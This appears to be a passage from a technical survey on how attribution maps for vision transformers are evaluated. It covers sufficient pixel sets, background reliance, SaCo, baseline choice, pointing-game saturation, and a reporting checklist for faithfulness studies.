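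According to a gradient-based version of the method, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels in ImageNet images to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near image borders. In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they came from the sky.

The networks may have learned real regularities in the dataset, or the search may have found an unnatural pattern that happens to produce the right output. Carter and colleagues argue that the networks learned real regularities. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image, and a ResNet18 reached 95.0% accuracy on the selected pixels of new images. Training and testing on random pixels gave 51.3%.

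This experiment doesn't settle the question, because the selection of pixels can reveal the class, as in other tests with retraining. The new network could learn to infer the first network's prediction, which was usually correct, from the positions and colours of the chosen pixels. The 51.3% for random pixels is better evidence of a real regularity, because random selection gives no information about the class.

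Another result fits the second explanation. A ResNet18 trained the same way on full images correctly classified only 25.8% of the first network's selected images. The pixels should have transferred better if they contained evidence that any good classifier learns to use. The result also shows how much the smallest sets can differ between two networks with the same architecture, which makes differences between architectures harder to interpret.

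Set size has no simple relation to error. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones, while Kelly and colleagues found that they had larger sets. The two groups studied different networks and also used different criteria. Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while Kelly and colleagues required only that the original class remain the top prediction.

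The problem is most serious for conclusions about single pixels and about how little of an image is enough for a network to classify it. Set sizes vary with the search method, the baseline value and the required confidence. Jiang and colleagues' comparison is less affected, because their search only shows or hides whole cells, so it can't assemble scattered pixels. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T had more sub-explanations than ResNet50 and LeViT-256 whether hidden cells were blurred or grey, so that difference probably comes from the networks themselves. The effects of normalization and of distilling DeiT-S are large but were measured only with blur. None of these experiments shows that attention alone makes a network combine more parts.

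### Reliance on background and other misleading cues

A sufficient set in the background shows that the classifier can reach its prediction without the object. For example, Chockler and colleagues found three sufficient sets in a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket". Two contained part of the racket and gave a confidence of about 0.23 each, while the third contained only the player's shorts and gave 0.25. The third set is a good reason to suspect that ResNet50 uses a misleading cue, but its prediction for the full photograph may still have depended on the racket.

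*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* measures the influence of the background while leaving almost all of the image visible. The method removes one token at a time from ViT-B/16 and records how much the probability of the correct class drops. It then divides the largest drop for a token outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop for a token inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the box.

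The study compares three versions of ViT-B/16: one trained with labels from the start and two pre-trained without labels, using DINO and MAE. For 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the average ratios were 0.64 for the first version, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. For 12,458 images that at least one version misclassified, the averages were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84, respectively. Models with the same architecture can therefore depend on surrounding patches to very different degrees. In some photographs, the most influential patches covered a watermark.

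A ratio can be high even when the model relies on legitimate evidence. Among correctly classified images, the class "space bar" had an average ratio of 4.99 with the first version, but the rest of a keyboard is a reasonable cue for a space bar. Dropping one token at a time also underestimates the influence of an object whose parts can replace each other, like patches A and B. A watermark that added just 0.02 to the three-patch classifier's score would look more influential than the object, although hiding the whole object would lower the score by 0.8.

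Swapping the background avoids both problems. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned networks on Waterbirds, where most training images show birds against a matching background. They then placed each of 11,788 birds on both a water and a land background, and measured how often a correct prediction stayed the same when the background changed. The table also gives accuracy on the group of test images with the lowest accuracy. BiT networks are large ResNets.

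| Network | Pre-training images | Same prediction | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12.8 million | 93.9% | 89.3% |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 12.8 million | 92.9% | 80.5% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 1.3 million | 71.9% | 44.6% |
| BiT-S-R50x3 | 1.3 million | 77.8% | 60.3% |

Changing the background reversed 28.1% of DeiT-B/16's correct predictions but 6.1% of ViT-B/16's, although the two models have the same architecture. The transformer did better than the convolutional network when pre-trained on more images and worse when pre-trained on fewer. The two transformers also differ in data augmentation, so the amount of pre-training may not explain the whole gap between them. Pasting cut-out birds onto new scenes can leave unnatural edges, but every image contains a complete bird and background, with no blank regions that could distort the network's prediction.

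## How the choice of test changes which explanation looks best

Every test of an attribution map has settings, such as what replaces a hidden patch and how many patches are hidden at once. Changing one setting can reverse the ranking of two methods on the same network, or make a real map score no better than a random one. Four studies measured these effects on vision transformers.

### SaCo: hiding one group of pixels at a time

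The deletion test removes pixels cumulatively. By the time it reaches the lowest-ranked pixels, the rest of the image is gone, so it can't measure what those pixels contribute to the intact image. It also uses only the pixels' ranking, not the sizes of their scores. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo) to address both problems.

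1. Sort the pixels by attribution score and divide them into $K$ groups of equal size, from highest to lowest.
2. Add up the scores in each group $i$ to get $s_i$.
3. Replace one group with the image's mean colour, leave everything else visible, and record the drop $\delta_i$ in the probability of the predicted class. Restore the group before hiding the next one.
4. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher score causes at least as large a drop as the other, add the difference between their scores to a running total. Otherwise, subtract it.
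5. Divide the total by the sum of all the differences.

As a formula,

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \delta_i \ge \delta_j,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a map gives three groups scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and hiding them one at a time lowers the class probability by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2.

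| Pair of groups | Difference in score | Drops | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.1 | +0.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.2 | +0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.6 and the differences to 1, so $F = 0.6/1 = 0.6$. Swapping the first two drops would make the contributions from both comparisons with the top group negative, and $F$ would be −0.6.

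SaCo gives more weight to pairs of groups whose scores differ more, but it uses only the order of the probability drops. If hiding the third group lowered the probability by 0.101 instead of 0.2, $F$ would still be 0.6. Sharpening the map to scores of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 raises $F$ to 0.87, even though the ranking and the deletion score stay the same.

Hiding groups one at a time also has the same problem with redundancy as occlusion. In the three-patch classifier where either A or B is enough, hiding any single patch causes no drop. Because the drops are tied, every pair counts as correctly ordered, and even a map that ranks the irrelevant patch C first gets a perfect score of 1. Exact ties are unlikely in a real network, but when groups can replace each other, tiny differences between the drops determine the score.

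### Random maps under SaCo and the older tests

Wu and colleagues tested ten methods based on gradients, relevance propagation or attention. They used three transformers (ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B) and three datasets, including ImageNet. As a control, they gave every pixel a random score. In a random map, the group with the higher score causes the larger drop about half the time, so the expected SaCo is zero. The random maps scored close to zero on all three datasets, and most of the ten methods scored above zero.

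The cumulative tests distinguished the random map from the other methods less clearly. On some of them, the random map beat established methods, including Transformer Attribution, which combines relevance propagation with attention gradients. In one photograph of a linnet, removing the top-ranked 30% of pixels lowered ViT-B's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the ranking came from Transformer Attribution, raw attention or random numbers.

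The form of the random map probably explains part of this result. Removing a random 10% of pixels takes about 26 of the 256 pixels from every patch, so it damages the whole image. Following a smooth map removes whole patches first, which transformers tolerate well. In Covert and colleagues' tests, which ranked and removed whole patches, random orders clearly did worst on deletion.

Integrated gradients, which also produce scattered pixel maps, fit this explanation. They ranked best on the three tests that removed the most important pixels first and worst on the one that removed the least important first. Removing scattered pixels lowers the class score quickly in either order, which counts as success in the first kind of test and failure in the second.

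SaCo scores depend on the number of groups. The table gives ImageNet scores, averaged over the three transformers, for Transformer Attribution and three of the attention-based methods.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| Attention rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |

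ATTCAT ranks sixth of the ten methods with five groups and second with twenty. Wu and colleagues recommend choosing the number of groups, $K$, to suit the purpose of the evaluation, which also lets evaluators choose a value that favours one method.

The finding that gradients improve attention maps depends less on such choices, at least in the size of the improvement. With ten groups, last-layer attention scored 0.184. Combining attention across layers raised the score to 0.245, adding gradients to the last layer raised it to 0.378, and doing both raised it to 0.456.

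SaCo's rank correlation with the older metrics was only 0.18 to 0.22, while the older metrics correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo measures something the others miss. But low agreement alone can't show which metric is closer to the truth, and the older metrics all use cumulative removal, which would make them agree even if they were wrong.

### Nine baseline values on one transformer

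SaCo always covers hidden pixels with the image's mean colour. Picard and colleagues kept the tests fixed and varied this covering, called the baseline. Besides running experiments on ResNet-50, they used nine baselines to score 6,000 explanations of a ViT with 16-pixel patches. The baselines they studied include black, the dataset's mean colour, random noise, shuffled pixels and versions of the image with scrambled frequencies.

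The deletion ranking of methods changed so much with the baseline that Picard and colleagues consider it as unreliable on the ViT as on ResNet-50. The insertion ranking was slightly more stable, but it depended on the baseline much more than it had on ResNet-50. They plot the rankings but don't summarise these changes in a single number.

They suggest that the transformer's architecture and data augmentation made insertion less stable, but they didn't test either. Their account of ResNet-50 suggests a possible mechanism. Insertion starts from an image unlike anything in the training data, and a map scores well if restoring its first few regions makes the input familiar to the network again. On ResNet-50, this effect is strong enough to give similar rankings with every baseline. A transformer tolerates missing patches better, so it may need fewer restored regions to reach that point, and the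 details of the baseline would then matter more. Confirming this would require measuring how unfamiliar each partly restored image is to the ViT.

A linear model shows why no neutral baseline exists. If the score is $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, replacing pixel $i$ with the value $c$ lowers it by

$$w_i\,(x_i - c).$$

If two pixels in a linear model have weights 1 and 2 and values 0.9 and 0.6, painting each one black ($c = 0$) lowers the score by 0.9 and 1.2 respectively, so the second pixel should rank first. With mid-grey ($c = 0.5$), the drops are 0.4 and 0.2, and the first pixel should rank first instead. Both rankings are correct, because importance here means how much a pixel changes the score compared with a particular replacement.

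Picard and colleagues prove that with a zero baseline, the best deletion order for a linear model is given by occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients, or the gradient multiplied by the input. They also conclude that plain gradients are optimal when noise between 0 and 1 is added to a pixel instead of replacing it. This second result has the wrong sign. The noise averages 0.5, so it raises the expected score by half the pixel's weight, $w_i/2$, and the reverse of the gradient order gives the lowest deletion score. The broader argument still holds, because the best order now depends only on the weights, not the pixel values.

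Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline either. Many papers on transformers rank methods by this difference, which other researchers had proposed as a stable alternative. Picard and colleagues tested it with ten baselines and twelve methods on a ResNet-50 and found that the rankings still changed with the baseline.

A good baseline should remove information without creating an unfamiliar image, and none of the common ones did both. ResNet-50 assigned a class with high confidence to several images that contained only the baseline. Filling the removed region with a generative model produces a more natural image but can restore the evidence the test is meant to remove, such as the snow around a husky when the classifier uses snow to recognise huskies.

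Picard and colleagues propose a separate baseline for each network, an image optimised so that the features entering the last layer are all zero. This baseline removed information with less distortion than the fixed baselines. However, each network is then scored with a different replacement image, which makes architectures harder to compare.

### Breast MRI: black patches against attention masking

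In a transformer, attention masking can remove image regions without the need to choose a replacement colour. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared it with three replacement values on breast MRI scans. Their classifier uses a vision transformer to process each scan as a series of slices, and predicts no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The maps they tested all came from attention and gradient methods rather than perturbation methods. These included Grad-CAM, which weights a network's late feature maps by the gradient of the class score.

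The table gives the area under the confidence curve as the top-ranked patches are removed, so lower is better. It covers six versions of the methods that make a separate map for each class.

| What hides the patches | Range over the six maps | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.346–0.358 | 0.355 |
| The scan's own darkest value | 0.323–0.388 | 0.476 |
| White | 0.332–0.383 | 0.409 |
| Attention masking | 0.336–0.447 | 0.512 |

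The maps did no better than a random order with black patches, but all six beat it with attention masking. This holds even though the paper gives inconsistent attention-masking scores for the two versions of one method, GMAR, which makes the upper end of the range uncertain. Its comparison of replacement strategies gives 0.412 for both versions, which would end the range at 0.417, while its detailed results give 0.445 and 0.447.

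The "black" value was ten standard deviations below the mean, darker than anything in the test scans. A network that gives the same three probabilities to every damaged scan would average about 0.33 across the classes, and all the scores with black patches are close to that. The first few black patches probably destroyed the prediction wherever they were placed, so missingness bias kept the test from distinguishing good rankings from bad ones.

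In Poolpol and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM and gradient rollout, which adds gradients to attention rollout, take the first two places with all four replacements. They sometimes swap places, but their confidence intervals always overlap. Changing the replacement mostly affects the distance between the methods and the random order. The researchers conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, which is a broader claim than their figures support. With white patches, five of the six maps have average scores at least 0.036 lower than random, although the researchers describe fixed replacement values in general as making the methods look random.

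The test set had only 116 cases, and the classifier's accuracy was 0.57. As Poolpol and colleagues point out, an inaccurate model can still have faithful explanations, because a faithful explanation only has to reflect what the model does. But such a model may start with low confidence, which leaves less room for the curves to separate. Results from one model on one difficult diagnosis also can't show how the methods would rank on stronger classifiers.

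Comparing a heatmap with a random control can reveal a failure that the heatmap's score alone would not. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) replaced each heatmap's ranking with a random order of pixels on WM-811K, a collection of semiconductor wafer maps. For ViT-Tiny, attention rollout scored 0.221 on deletion, where lower is better, against 0.480 for the random order. For DenseNet121, a convolutional network, the heatmap did worse than the random order, scoring 0.544 against 0.508.

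### Class-specific and class-agnostic maps

Attention weights are the same for every class, while Grad-CAM produces a different map for each one. A deletion test records the score of one class, so a map made for that class has an advantage. Poolpol and colleagues measured this advantage by averaging each gradient method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class wouldn't cancel out.

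| Method | Deletion, map for one class | Deletion, averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Grad-CAM goes from clearly ahead of the attention maps to clearly behind them. Much of its lead therefore came from information about the class, not from a better way of finding important regions in general. However, the averaged version also replaces positive gradients with absolute ones, which may account for part of the drop.

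The fair comparison depends on the question. A radiologist who asks why the network predicted "malignant" instead of "benign" needs a class-specific map, so using class information is a strength there. The averaged maps are the better comparison when the question is whether gradients or attention weights locate influential regions more accurately. RISE, LIME, HSIC and Shapley values all start from one class's score, so their leads over attention rollout come partly from using class information.

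### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The fourth study, the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, kept the images and tests fixed and varied the network. It covers ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six newer transformers or hybrids. Some of these restrict attention to local windows, and two replace softmax attention with a linear form that needs less compute. The 13 explanation methods include occlusion, RISE and LIME but not Sobol indices or HSIC.

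The main ranking uses the pointing game on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The rankings of methods had an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), on a scale where unrelated rankings average 0 and identical ones score 1. The correlation was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, one of the networks with linear attention. Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2.

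Some of the disagreement comes from close scores on ResNet-50, where eight of the eleven applicable methods were between 0.92 and 0.98. Differences of a few hundredths determine much of the ranking there, which would lower the correlation even if the methods behaved alike on both networks. Large falls like Grad-CAM's are better evidence that success on a convolutional network doesn't carry over.

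The table compares some of the methods. Sensitivity is the largest relative change in the map after slight changes to the image, so lower values mean more stable maps. The times are averages over the networks.

| Method | Pointing game, ResNet-50 | Pointing game, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.995 | 11.0 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.186 | 0.67 |
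| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.677 | 1.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.939 | 0.03 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | 0.090 | 0.04 |
| Random point | 0.61 | 0.61 | – | – |

RISE was among the most stable methods on ViT-B/16 and had the best average rank for stability across the eight networks. However, a map can easily be stable without being informative. Attention rollout was even more stable on ViT-B/16, but its map was nearly flat and its pointing score was close to chance. RISE's maps were also very diffuse, and each patch's value includes the average class score, which makes any change look relatively small.

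Faithfulness correlation barely separated the methods. All its averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no method that ranked consistently higher across the networks ($p = 0.57$). This is unsurprising because each run changed only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than the area of one patch, and transformers hardly react to the loss of one patch. Each correlation also came from only 20 runs. With no real relation, a correlation over 20 points has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$. The spread between images was 0.22 to 0.25, so the scores for single images look like pure noise.

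Despite this result, the methods may differ in faithfulness, and faithfulness correlation might still distinguish them in other settings. Covert and colleagues found large differences on ImageNette when they hid far more of the image. Nishankar and colleagues limit their own conclusion to the settings they used.

The benchmark has other limits. It used one random seed, so it doesn't show how much RISE's or LIME's map would change with new masks, and it estimated sensitivity from only three altered copies of each image. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, which mixes the effects of architecture and size. Nishankar and colleagues also took the absolute value of every attribution before scoring the maps, so a region that LIME found to lower the class score could become the map's highest point. The stability results also depend on the implementation. In a second version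 of the test on 100 images, Grad-CAM's average sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 0.27 instead of 1.94.

### Why the pointing game saturates

The pointing game checks only whether a map's highest point falls inside a box, and the boxes in these photographs are large and mostly central. They cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. When the ViT-B/16 scores are rescaled so that random is 0 and perfect is 1, occlusion drops from 0.76 to 0.38, RISE from 0.73 to 0.31 and LIME from 0.87 to 0.67.

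Any compact map that peaks near the centre scores close to 1 on this test. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a fixed bell-shaped map that doesn't use the image scores at or near the maximum. The score expected by chance varies with the dataset. In one comparison in Fel's thesis, always pointing at the centre scores 27.8%, against 37.7% for a plain gradient map.

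A stricter version measures the share of the whole map's attribution that falls within the object's exact outline. A map that spread attribution evenly would score 0.18 on the benchmark's photographs. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B, a transformer with windowed attention, fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. The ranking also changed. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary under noise, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues computed this score only for gradient methods and Grad-CAM variants, so it can't be used to check the results for occlusion, RISE and LIME.

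### Localization when the model uses the background

A localization score depends on where the classifier's evidence lies and whether the map finds it. Since both are unknown, even a perfect measure of overlap with the object can't establish whether a map is faithful. Suppose a classifier relies on the object in 70% of photographs and on the background in the rest. A perfectly faithful map would point to the object 70% of the time, while a program that outlines the object without using the classifier would score 100%. The program would rank higher, and changing the faithful map to score above 70% would make it less faithful. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes the same problem and reports localization separately from deletion and insertion.

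Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found that better localization scores did not come with consistently better perturbation scores. They trained one ResNet-50 to identify three types of brain tumour, and a second with an added objective that keeps its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The added objective raised the pointing-game score from 27% to 36% and the share of attribution inside the tumour from 11% to 18%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and both models scored 0.57 on a third perturbation test.

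Other researchers had already shown that the type of tumour in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. Both networks identified pituitary tumours with over 94% accuracy, while their maps pointed to the tumour less than 13% of the time. The maps may be poor, or the networks may use the surrounding anatomy, and the maps' overlap with the tumour isn't enough to determine which. The experiment compares maps of two networks with one random seed, so small differences in the perturbation scores mean little.

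Swapping the background, as Ghosal and colleagues did with birds, can show whether a prediction depends on it. A map that highlights the background is likely to be wrong only if the prediction follows the object and not the background.

### What a careful study should report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and they propose a ten-item checklist for stating them. The tests used to compare methods need the same care. For a vision transformer, a study should report:

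- **A random ranking under every test.** The breast MRI maps looked no worse with black patches than with attention masking until the random order showed that they were at chance. The control should rank whole patches if the maps do, because scattered pixels cause a different kind of damage.
- **Several removal methods, with separate results.** Picard and colleagues' rankings changed with the baseline. Averaging the scores over several baselines reduces the influence of any one of them but can hide a reversal. At least one removal method should differ from the one that produced or optimised the map, so that the test isn't circular.
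- **The prediction for a fully hidden image.** Some baselines still lead to a confident prediction, and the deletion curve then measures the replacement as well as the missing content.
- **Results at several step sizes.** ATTCAT rose from sixth to second place when SaCo's groups became smaller. Showing both the cumulative and the one-at-a-time test also helps to reveal redundancy.
- **Whether each map is specific to a class and keeps its signs.** Grad-CAM lost its lead over attention maps when Poolpol and colleagues averaged it over classes.
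- **A centre-point score and a background swap beside any localization result.** The first shows how much of the score comes from photographs with large central objects, and the second whether the object is the right target.
- **A weight-randomisation check.** This replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checks that the map changes. The fixed bell-shaped map that saturates the pointing game would fail at once. Passing isn't proof of faithfulness, since a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong regions.
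- **Variation across seeds and the number of runs per score.** Twenty runs per image left faithfulness correlation indistinguishable from noise in the eight-network benchmark.
- **Results on the architecture in question.** Grad-CAM's near-perfect pointing score on ResNet-50 gave no warning that it would fall below chance on EfficientViT-B2.
- **Controls for leaks when a test retrains the network.** With position embeddings, ROAR can measure what the shape of the removed area reveals about the class.
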